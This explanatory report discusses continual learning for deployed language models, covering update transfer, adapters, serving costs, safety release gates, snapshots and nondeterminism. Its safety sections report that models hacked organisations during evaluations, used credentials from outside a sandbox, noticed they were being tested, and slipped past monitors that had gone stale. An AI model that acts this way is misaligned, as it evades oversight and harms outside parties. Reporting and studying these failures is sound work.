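Their software sends only the changed weights. Each one takes 6 bytes, 4 for its position and 2 for its value, whereas a full transfer uses 2 bytes for every weight. If a fraction *ρ* of the weights has changed, the transfer shrinks by a factor of 1/(3*ρ*), which is about 54 when *ρ* is 0.62%. Further compression would raise that to about 100. On 128 Nvidia chips, with the machines' fast networking switched off, the uncompressed version cut the update time for a 106-billion-weight model from 45.6 seconds to 2.26 seconds. In a separate test on the 30-billion-weight model, the received copy matched a full transfer bit for bit at every update. For a 671-billion-weight model, the researchers only projected a drop from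 nearly five minutes to about ten seconds.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) tested a lossless method of the same kind over the public internet and reached a similar conclusion. Such systems still have overheads that the transfer time does not include. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) points out that several of them keep a complete earlier copy of the weights just to find what has changed, and proposes a way to avoid this. Sending all the weights is also practical on a good network. Hu and colleagues cite a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that it can refresh all trillion weights of a Kimi model across thousands of chips in about 20 seconds.

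Cursor trained Composer 2 with the infrastructure company Fireworks, using four clusters far apart. Fireworks' Dmytro Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital that training produced a new 1 TB set of weights every five to fifteen minutes, one per step, and that the changes were about 20 times smaller than the full set. The changes usually reached the other clusters in under a minute, and each server paused for perhaps 30 seconds to swap them in. This is the companies' own account, without published measurements. Cursor ships updates to users by the same route every few hours. A 30-second pause every five hours takes up less than 0.2% of a server's time, so even a pause several times longer would matter little.

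The savings depend on small training steps. An update that combines hundreds of steps, or that adds new knowledge through supervised fine-tuning, may change many more weights. By the formula above, once a third of the weights have changed, the list of changes is as large as the full copy. The developer then sends the full copy, which takes a few minutes of network time at worst. As of late 2026, distributing a shared update is no longer a strong reason to keep a model frozen.

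### A full copy for every customer

Giving each customer private weights is a much harder problem. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 TB, so full copies for a million customers would take up one exabyte. The developer could keep inactive customers' copies on cheap disks and load each one when its owner logs in. Over the fast network in Hu and colleagues' tests, which moved about 280 GB a second into each machine, loading one copy would take about four seconds.

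Serving a private copy costs more than loading it. The chips holding the copy can serve only its owner, who usually wants one answer at a time, so the batch size is one. In the first example, this would raise the cost from 8 cents to $17 per million tokens. A company with thousands of employees could fill its own batches, so a private copy might make sense for it. For an individual, the chips would be idle most of the time while weights were read from memory.

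The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few for each token. Kimi 2.5, the open model on which Cursor built Composer 2, has a trillion weights, of which about 30 billion are active for any one token. Dzhulgakov described a layer that sends each token to 8 of 384 experts. If the experts for 200 requests were picked at random, the batch would need more than 98% of them, so it reads nearly all the weights even though each token uses few. Reading a 1 TB model takes one chip 200 milliseconds. Spreading the model over ten chips cuts that to 20 milliseconds, but the ten chips have enough computing power for ten times as many requests. A mixture-of-experts model therefore needs more simultaneous users before it becomes cheap to serve. A private copy would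 keep the whole terabyte in memory for one user, with each token using only 3% of it.

### Many adapters on one base

A LoRA adapter avoids most of this waste because everyone shares the same large base model. For a square weight table 8,192 wide, an adapter of rank 16 (the width of its two thin tables) has 2 × 8,192 × 16 numbers, 1/256 as many as the table itself. If every table in a trillion-weight model had that shape, one customer's adapter would take up about 4 GB, and a million adapters would take up about 4 petabytes, which ordinary disks can hold.

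Mixture-of-experts models need larger adapters, because the tables inside each expert are usually narrower. For a table of 8,192 by 2,048, a rank-16 adapter has about 1% as many numbers as the table, and an adapter that covered every expert would be roughly 10 GB. A developer could adapt only the parts that all tokens share, which would make the adapter far smaller, though it might also learn less.

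*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of the method, describes how one batch can serve customers with different adapters. The software multiplies all the requests by the shared weights together, then adds each customer's small correction, *B*(*Ax*), where *x* is the input to the layer. The corrections require very little extra computation, but the chip has to read each adapter separately. In the first example, where the chip reads 100 GB of weights per step, each adapter adds about 0.4 GB. If all 200 requests come from different customers, the step takes 36 milliseconds instead of 20, and the chip produces about 5,600 tokens a second instead of 10,000. That is still over a hundred times as many tokens as it would produce for one private copy.

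The best-known measurements predate today's trillion-weight models. *S-LoRA* (2023) served 2,000 adapters at once on a shared base. Total output fell slightly as the number of adapters grew, then levelled off at about 100 adapters, because the number of different adapters in any one batch stopped rising. With few adapters, the system produced up to four times as much as a standard server that kept a full model for each variant. *LoRA Land* (2024) offered 25 specialised versions of a small model, Mistral-7B, to thousands of users from a single chip. It loaded each adapter when a request for it arrived and moved idle ones to cheaper memory or disk. Loading a 4 GB adapter this way would take less than a fifth of a second even on the slower network in Hu and colleagues' tests.

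Adapters also make caching less useful. If an adapter changes the keys and values, two customers with different adapters can't share cache entries for the same system prompt. Each customer can still reuse the cache entries for their own earlier text, which provide most of the savings in a long coding session.

### What providers sell

Of the closed-model sellers whose terms are easiest to compare, the two largest have moved in opposite directions on fine-tuning. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service lost access to training in May 2026, and those that had stopped using their tuned models lost it in July. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new training job. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

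OpenAI's November price list includes fine-tuning only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both marked as deprecated. Training costs $25 per million tokens for GPT-4.1 and $5 for GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI also sold reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a customer supplies a way to score answers instead of examples to copy. It cost $100 per hour of training on o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, but OpenAI scheduled that model's shutdown for October 2026. The company sells shared variants for particular fields, such as a legal version of GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as the general one. It calls this a "model configuration", which may or may not involve different weights.

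On 20 November 2026, Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available, along with continuous tuning, which lets a customer train a tuned model further as new examples arrive. Continuous tuning is the closest thing to per-customer continual learning that a major developer sells as a standard product, although the customer has to collect the examples and start each job. Flash is one of Google's smaller, cheaper lines. The notes announcing three Gemini 4 models that month do not list tuning among the models' features.

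On Google's global service, a tuned model costs the same per token as the base model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, that is $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens until the end of 2026. In specific regions, a tuned model costs 1.5 times as much. These prices alone don't establish Google's costs, since it may accept a lower margin to win business customers. But equal pricing would be hard to sustain if each tuned model needed its own chips. Google Cloud explains that its service uses adapters, which suggests that serving costs alone did not force OpenAI to leave the market.

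Google's tuning service is far from a model that learns every day. By default, a customer can count on running only one tuning job at a time, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. For the older Gemini 2.5 models, according to documentation from December 2025, a text dataset could have at most 10 million examples or 1 GB, and the maximum adapter size was 16 for the Flash models and 8 for Pro. Google's service guarantees also did not cover tuning for these models.

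Adapters also make it harder to update the shared base model often. Each adapter is trained for one base model, so it may be less accurate on a new one, or unusable if the new network has a different shape. If each customer trained three times on a million tokens of examples, rebuilding an adapter at OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1 mini would cost $15. For a million customers, that would be $15 million for every new base. A developer that updated its base weekly would have to find a cheaper way to move adapters to each new base, or keep old bases running for customers who depend on them.

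### The cost of each design

We can roughly compare the designs by their use of chip memory. Suppose a provider runs a 1 TB model on groups of ten chips with 200 GB of memory each, leaving each group 1 TB after loading the weights. At any moment, 10,000 users have a conversation open, each with a 5 GB cache. Each adapter has rank 16 and takes up 4 GB.

| Design | Memory that each active user adds | Chips for 10,000 users |
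|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 5 GB | 500 |
| An adapter for each customer | 9 GB | About 900 |
| An adapter that trains during the session | About 71 GB | About 7,000 |
| A full copy for each customer | About 1,005 GB | About 50,000 |

A shared update leaves the provider in the first row, except briefly, while old and new versions run side by side. An adapter for each customer nearly doubles the number of chips under these assumptions, which is affordable for a business product but expensive for a free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. A smaller adapter reduces this increase, and one of rank 4 would add only 1 GB per user.

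Within-session updates need more memory than finished adapters because training requires extra working memory. A common training method stores a full-precision copy of each trainable weight, its gradient and two running averages. This takes about 16 bytes per weight, so a rank-16 adapter needs around 62 GB while it trains. The figure in the table assumes that every session trains at once. A provider could train them in turn, but each gradient step also takes computation and makes the conversation's cache out of date. To stay exact, the software would have to reprocess all 50,000 tokens after every step, instead of only the new ones.

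Designs such as Titans avoid most of this because they change only a small memory module. If that module takes up a few hundred megabytes, it is smaller than the cache of one long conversation, and a chip can keep one for each user in the batch. It is still unclear how much a module of that size can learn.

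## Safety testing and the decision to release

A provider can load a new checkpoint onto its whole fleet in minutes, but testing whether it is safe to release takes longer, and the results apply only to that checkpoint. Frontier developers therefore put each new model through a release gate, the tests and approvals required before users get access.

### One model at the gate

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Like the June pair, they share one set of weights, and Fable has the stricter safeguards. The company published them with a system card, a developer's account of how it tested a model and what risks it found.

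Some tests measure dangerous capabilities. The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own safety framework, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

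Fable 5.1 was stronger at cybersecurity than any model Anthropic had previously released. Anthropic gave its classifiers a wide safety margin and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. Testers also deliberately attack such safeguards, a practice the industry calls red-teaming. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards) that it would rate as critical.

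Anthropic also examines how far a model could automate the company's own research, since a model that speeds up work on its successors leaves people less time to check them. The company rated this risk low for Mythos 5.1 because the model remained well below the level of its researchers and engineers. Separate tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, were consistent with that rating.

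Alignment tests look for signs that a model will act against its developer's intentions. In this area, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. On 30 July, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the company had announced that its staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.

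Anthropic announced the next version about ten weeks later in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute, METR and an organisation called Frontier Design tested it before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. In most of them a model could succeed only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, so a change of 0.1 in the version number came with a large change in behaviour.

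People at the company decide whether to release a model by weighing the test results against thresholds the company wrote, and outsiders sometimes dispute their conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, titled one section of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". That same month, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

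Developers seldom publish how long each stage takes, but one published figure covers a whole delay. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post sceptical of Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that it had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months because of the delay.

### What prompts a new test

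The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out the rule behind the large developers' frameworks. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must delay release or further development until certain protections are in place. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get that help from it. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published detailed frameworks of this kind by 2024.

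A commitment of this kind depends on someone noticing that the model has acquired the capability. When models are released separately, each release is a natural occasion to check. Amodei now wants the law to require risk assessments earlier as well, when a company starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using one internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

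A model that learned from use would start training once and be released once, but it could acquire a dangerous capability months later, when nobody had a reason to check. A safety framework for such a model would need a different trigger for testing, such as a fixed interval or a measured amount of change.

### Testing a model that changes every five hours

If a frontier developer produced a checkpoint every five hours, about as often as Cursor does, and still required two weeks of safety testing before release, about 67 new checkpoints would appear while testers worked on one.

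The developer could overlap the evaluations and start a new one for each checkpoint. Users would then get a new version every five hours, each two weeks old, but 67 evaluations would be running at any time, all partly done by people. Alternatively, the developer could test one checkpoint in 67 and release about 26 versions a year. A two-week evaluation therefore allows a model to learn from use, but what it learns reaches users at least two weeks late.

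Small declines in safety, like small gains in ability, take large samples to detect. Suppose the current model passes 90% of some set of safety tasks and an update lowers that to 89%. The number of tasks that each checkpoint must attempt is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is 0.90 and *p*₂ is 0.89. The 1.96 limits false alarms to one comparison in 20, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of catching a real drop of this size. The answer is about 14,700 tasks. For 67 checkpoints that comes to almost a million tasks every two weeks, for one kind of behaviour. A developer can afford this for short questions with automatic marking. If an AI agent needs an hour for each task, however, a single checkpoint would take 14,700 hours of agent time.

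Giving both checkpoints the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because only the tasks on which their results differ affect the comparison. If the update fails 2% of tasks that the old version passed and passes 1% that the old version failed, about 2,350 tasks are enough. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because a model that samples its tokens at random can pass a task once and fail it the next time with the same weights.

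More testing also produces more false alarms. If each test has a one-in-20 chance of wrongly flagging a harmless update, one test on each of 67 harmless updates would raise about three false alarms, and 20 independent tests on each would raise about 67. The developer could demand stronger evidence before stopping an update, but would then miss more real declines or need to test on more tasks.

Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. If a model behaves well in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. At that confidence level, ruling out a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, yet a failure that rare would occur many times a day in a service with millions of users. Testers can collect evidence about a frozen model for months, but after an update they can't be sure how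 much of it still applies.

### How a test result goes out of date

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said machine learning students learn that mixing training and testing is "almost a sin", according to Transformer. A model that has trained on the test questions may have memorised the answers, so its score is a poor measure of how well it handles new questions. Choi worried that a model that keeps learning after deployment breaks this rule, and that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore".

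The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described how this could happen without any attacker. In its example, a coding assistant refuses to help with hacking, and some users reply, often truthfully, that they are security professionals. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies users, it gradually learns to give in when they push back. After thousands of conversations it refuses less often, and the original report on its refusals is no longer accurate.

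Testing the model continuously would not fully solve the problem, because a model that learns from all its traffic also learns from the tests. It might learn to recognise them and behave more cautiously during them. Something similar already happens with frozen models. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A developer that chooses which logs to train on could at least exclude the testers' conversations.

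Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, state the assumption behind present testing formally. They describe a system after turn *t* of session *s* by its internal state *z*(*s*,*t*), which includes its weights, its stored memories and the conversation so far. Its answer to an input *x* is a draw from the distribution

*p*( · | *z*(*s*,*t*), *x*)

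A frozen system's state *z*(*s*,*t*) equals its initial state *z*(0,0) at every turn and session, so its answers depend only on the input, and a test on release day describes the system every later user will use. If the state can change, two users who ask the same question may in effect be talking to different systems.

By this definition, most chatbots are already not quite frozen, because a long conversation or a file of saved notes changes *z* while the weights stay fixed. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that safeguards and accuracy can deteriorate over long conversations. They expect changing the weights to carry similar risks, partly because training on one thing can alter another. When one developer rewarded a model for a "Nerdy" personality, the model also began to mention goblins more often. Fine-tuning on narrow kinds of bad behaviour has made models misbehave more broadly. The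 filters that monitor a deployed model can also become outdated when its weights change, since developers calibrate them on the released checkpoint.

The researchers accept that testing a system after every change is infeasible when changes are frequent and differ between users. They propose running copies of the system through many simulated histories before release to map the behaviours it could develop, then using monitors to forecast how each deployed copy's behaviour will change. Nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model. The researchers expect obstacles like those in other dynamical systems, where small initial differences can lead to very different outcomes.

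These arguments apply less to a shared update than to per-customer weights or within-session updates, because the developer can hold back a shared update until the tests are complete. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave new versions from AI providers out of their main concern for a related reason, which is that a provider issues each one deliberately. The main problem with a shared update is therefore the cost and delay of repeating the tests.

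### Keeping the certified file recoverable

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is "not GPU time" but "loss of certification". After a release, a model accumulates benchmark reports, red-team reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all for one exact file. Any ordinary update produces a different file, and the people who rely on the model have to rebuild that evidence. The paper does not compare the two burdens quantitatively, but the claim is plausible, since training on a small sample of traffic takes little compute, while a full evaluation takes the time of specialists inside and outside the company.

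Their remedy uses the rounding in a compressed model. A 4-bit file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, together with a scale that a group of weights shares. Suppose neighbouring codes stand for 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52. Any weight between 0.49 and 0.51 rounds to 0.50, so training can move a weight from 0.500 to 0.507 without changing the code in the file. The researchers call this interval a cell. They keep the update in a separate file and add it to the released weights when the model runs:

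served weight = released weight + *M* × tanh(*s* × *u*)

Here *u* comes from a small low-rank table like those of a LoRA adapter, *s* is a fixed multiplier, and *M* is the largest change that keeps the weight in its cell, 0.01 in this example. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so training cannot move the weight out of its cell. Removing the update file restores the released model exactly, and rounding the served weights gives the original codes.

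Researchers wrote 83% to 99% of a set of real facts into published 4-bit versions of the open models Qwen3 and Gemma. They confirmed that every constrained weight still rounded to its original code. The largest model they tried had 27 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model.

In a model with 1.7 billion weights, the cells ran out of room for new material after the equivalent of about two to three and a half first tasks. The operator can then round the updated weights afresh and issue a new file, which restores the room but counts as a new major version. Each new file lowered the model's average score across four general tests by about 0.8 points. In two runs of six tasks each, a model with 8 billion weights rehearsed old material and received a new file after every second task. It kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on each earlier task, but it learned later tasks less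 well, and its initial recall of a new task fell from 76% to 38% over the first run.

This method preserves less than the word "certification" suggests. Liu and colleagues state that the updated model is a different function from the released one and that they do not claim the release's validation carries over. An operator gets a guaranteed way back to the tested model and a limit on how far each weight can move, but a model can stay within that limit and still behave very differently. When one update went wrong in training, the researchers forced all its weights back into their cells. Every code in the file was intact, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was above two million, compared with tens for a working model.

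### Lighter tests for smaller updates

A developer does not need to run every pre-release test on every update. It could run a few hours of automated tests on each small update and reserve red-teaming, outside evaluation and dangerous-capability tests for major versions. Many engineers already release software this way, and the approach would work well for updates shared by all users if the developer could tell which updates are small.

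The number of changed weights is a poor guide to when a model needs a full test, as GPT-6 Astra's tiny but powerful edit to Qwen showed. It would be better to measure how much the model's answers have changed since the last fully tested checkpoint, so that many small changes in one direction eventually lead to a full test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limits of this kind, which it calls drift bounds, along with logs of what the model learned. It also suggests that researchers might one day check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal survive each batch of updates. It concedes that none of these tools is fully developed.

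In Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), *Provably Safe Model Updates*, a mathematical guarantee takes the place of some of the repeated testing. The researchers search for a region *T* around the current weights *θ* in which every possible setting of the weights *θ*′ meets a requirement:

average of *φ*(*θ*′, *x*, *y*) ≤ *δ*, for every *θ*′ in *T*

The function *φ* scores the model on an input *x* with correct answer *y*, for example by its error rate on an old task, and *δ* is the highest average score the developer will accept. If an update would take the weights outside the region *T*, software moves them to the nearest point inside it. The guarantee holds whatever data produced the update, so it would cover malicious examples as well as careless ones. With several requirements, the weights must stay where all the regions overlap, which leaves less room to learn. In the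 extreme case, the region contains only the current weights, and the guarantee holds because the model is frozen.

The method matched or outperformed existing ways of preventing forgetting on small problems such as recognising handwritten digits, classifying small photographs and detecting hate speech. Frontier models are much larger, and their most important requirements are difficult to express as an average score. A developer can measure accuracy on labelled examples, but has no comparable set for a requirement such as "gives no meaningful help with a biological weapon". The guarantee is also based on a finite sample, so it holds only with high probability.

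Graded gates would still let some faults through. Suppose light tests clear every update, and every two weeks the developer begins a two-week evaluation of the latest checkpoint. A fault that only the full evaluation can detect would remain in service for two to four weeks. The developer could limit the harm by keeping the last fully tested checkpoint ready to restore immediately, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. A few weeks of slightly worse advice from a coding assistant may be acceptable. But if an update made a model able to help build a weapon, someone could use it to do irreversible damage in that time, so the developer would need to run at least the dangerous-capability tests before each release.

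### Pauses and waiting periods in late 2026

While such proposals had yet to be put into practice, the large developers tightened their release checks. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reports. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. By November it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz described in early December as the latest frontier model. Holding back one version had delayed the product line by about two months at most.

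In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, proposed laws on testing and on the pace of development, and announced what Anthropic would do. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety and security work is not ready by then. It also delayed full internal use of one frontier model. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it paused the general release of new advanced models. Tech Trenches describes this more narrowly, as a hold on some newer models until the classifiers that block misuse improve.

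Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human involvement. Safety and security work is exempt, so researchers can study the new model during the wait. According to Mynavi News, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

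Critics found the 14 days too short and too hard to check. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that there would be six more generations of Claude after self-improvement took off. At 14 days each, the waits would total only 84 days. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone knows when training ended and decides which work counts as safety research. It adds that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, listing it as a business risk.

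The 14-day rule doesn't provide for a model that keeps learning after release, because the wait starts when training ends. With a new checkpoint every five hours, if every checkpoint counted as a new model, researchers would always have to use one at least 67 updates old, or 432 updates old under a 90-day rule. If a checkpoint counted only when it clearly advanced the frontier on its own, the wait might never begin, even if hundreds of small gains added up to a much more capable model. The pause on releases has the same gap, since Anthropic would have to decide whether an update to a model already on sale is a release.

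Embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, would suit continual learning better. Under Amodei's plan, they would assess a company's training pipelines and processes as well as its finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. An evaluator who knew which logs a company trained on, which updates it rejected and why could judge the method that produces the checkpoints without fully testing each one. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has said it will admit them in some form. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that companies are granting less than the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that outside tests make much difference if a developer can release a model regardless of the results.

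## Why customers need a model that stays the same

An update that passes every safety test can still break a customer's software. Many businesses write programs that depend on how one model usually answers, down to its punctuation, and a change can stop a program from working even when the new answers are better. Developers therefore sell snapshots, which are named and usually dated versions that they promise to keep unchanged for a stated time.

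### What businesses build on a snapshot

Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims. Its staff spend weeks wording a prompt that makes the model answer "[yes]" or "[no]", and a program reads the answer and passes the claim to the right department. The staff also keep several hundred old claims with known outcomes and rerun them after every change, a practice called regression testing. If the developer changes the model, the staff have to repeat the tests and perhaps reword the prompt.

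Small changes in a model matter more when a task has many steps. If a claim passes through ten automated steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, about 90% of claims come out right. If an update lowers that rate to 98%, only about 82% do.

A fixed version also helps when something has gone wrong. If a claimant complains in September about a decision made in March, the insurer can send the same claim to the same snapshot and see how it responds. If results get worse while the model is fixed, the staff can look for the fault in their own prompt, data or code. If they switch to a newer model and regret it, they can go back, provided the old one is still available. Scientists also need fixed versions, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that no longer exists.

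### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known study of how updates affect customers, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

Critics objected that the study partly measured formatting and style, and its own figures support this objection. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the testing site could not run code with those marks. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version still solved 52%, so GPT-4's programming had improved.

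The prime-number test shows that the June version stopped following the prompt's instruction to work step by step, but it shows little about how well that version could have worked through the problems. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, nearly always answering that the number was not prime. Since half the numbers were prime, the June version scored about 50%.

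But a change of format can harm a customer as much as a loss of ability. When asked to answer yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March but only 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalised the first letter. The insurer's program, which searches for "[yes]", would have failed on "[Yes]".

An average can also hide many individual changes. GPT-4's score on a US medical exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of those changes are due to chance. When GPT-3.5 was given the same survey questions twice, the March version changed 2.8% of its answers and the June version changed 7%. An insurer that runs 500 test claims through a model that changes 5% of its answers between identical runs should expect about 25 changed answers even if the model stays the same.

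Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends measuring this noise first, by comparing two samples from the same model. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to see what his tests could detect. When one of the models reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A business that tests an updated model with reasoning on, then turns reasoning off to save money, could miss this kind of change.

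### Snapshots, aliases and retirement dates

Developers also offer aliases, names that they can point at a different version at any time. OpenAI's chat-latest follows the model that paying ChatGPT users get. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated this alias on 24 November 2026 and will keep updating it regularly, but recommends the GPT-6.2 family for business software. On Google's cloud service, an auto-updated alias moves to each new stable version on release, according to Google's *Model versions*.

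A customer who uses an alias, a model name that the provider can point at newer versions, may not notice when the model changes. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same OpenAI alias, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

A snapshot avoids this, but only until the developer retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews (early versions for customers to try). It can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for any publicly released model. In mid-2026, Google promised advance notice for stable models without saying how much, and its *Gemini deprecations* listed the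 earliest possible shutdown dates.

| Developer | Minimum notice | Recent example | Time from release to shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for general models | GPT-5, ending 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Google | Not stated for stable models | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ending no earlier than 16 October 2026 | At least 16 months |

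These promises have limits. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027. OpenAI lists no reason for the shorter notice, and a developer on its Developer Community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". Preview models can get even less notice. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026, less than four months after its release. Customers had 11 days to move, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Preview Deprecated March 9*, a blog post by the AI vendor ModelsLab. A reply in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's developer forum, gives two weeks as the minimum.

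Developers retire models partly to save capacity. Anthropic does so to make room for new releases, and OpenAI's email to customers in *Deprecation notice* cites reliability and simpler model selection. An old model with few users is also expensive to serve, because too few requests arrive to fill its batches. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement has downsides for users who value a particular model and for researchers who need it for comparison. It has committed to preserve the weights of retired models and hopes to make them available again one day.

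OpenAI may let customers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Other customers can use a snapshot for a year or two, which is long enough for a business to plan its switch to another model but too short for a scientist who wants to repeat an experiment five years later.

### Fixed weights, different answers

Even a snapshot's answers vary, mainly because the software picks tokens at random. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

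probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The sum runs over all possible tokens *j*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of choosing the token with the highest score approaches 100%.

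Small differences accumulate because each token becomes part of the text that the model continues. If two runs have a 95% chance of picking the same token at each step, their 100-token answers will match completely only about 0.6% of the time.

Customers who want repeatable answers have often set the temperature to zero, but Anthropic is removing this option. The 21 October 2026 version of its API (the interface customers' software uses to call its models) no longer has the setting, and the company suggests guiding the model through the prompt instead.

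Even at a temperature of zero, most services do not always give the same answer to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why. The lab asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

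The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A chip splits up its additions differently depending on how many requests it is processing together, which depends on how busy the service is. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of a calculation, and occasionally which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. The lab found that the calculations used to run a language model are normally unaffected by the unpredictable order in which the chip's parallel parts finish, which many engineers had blamed.

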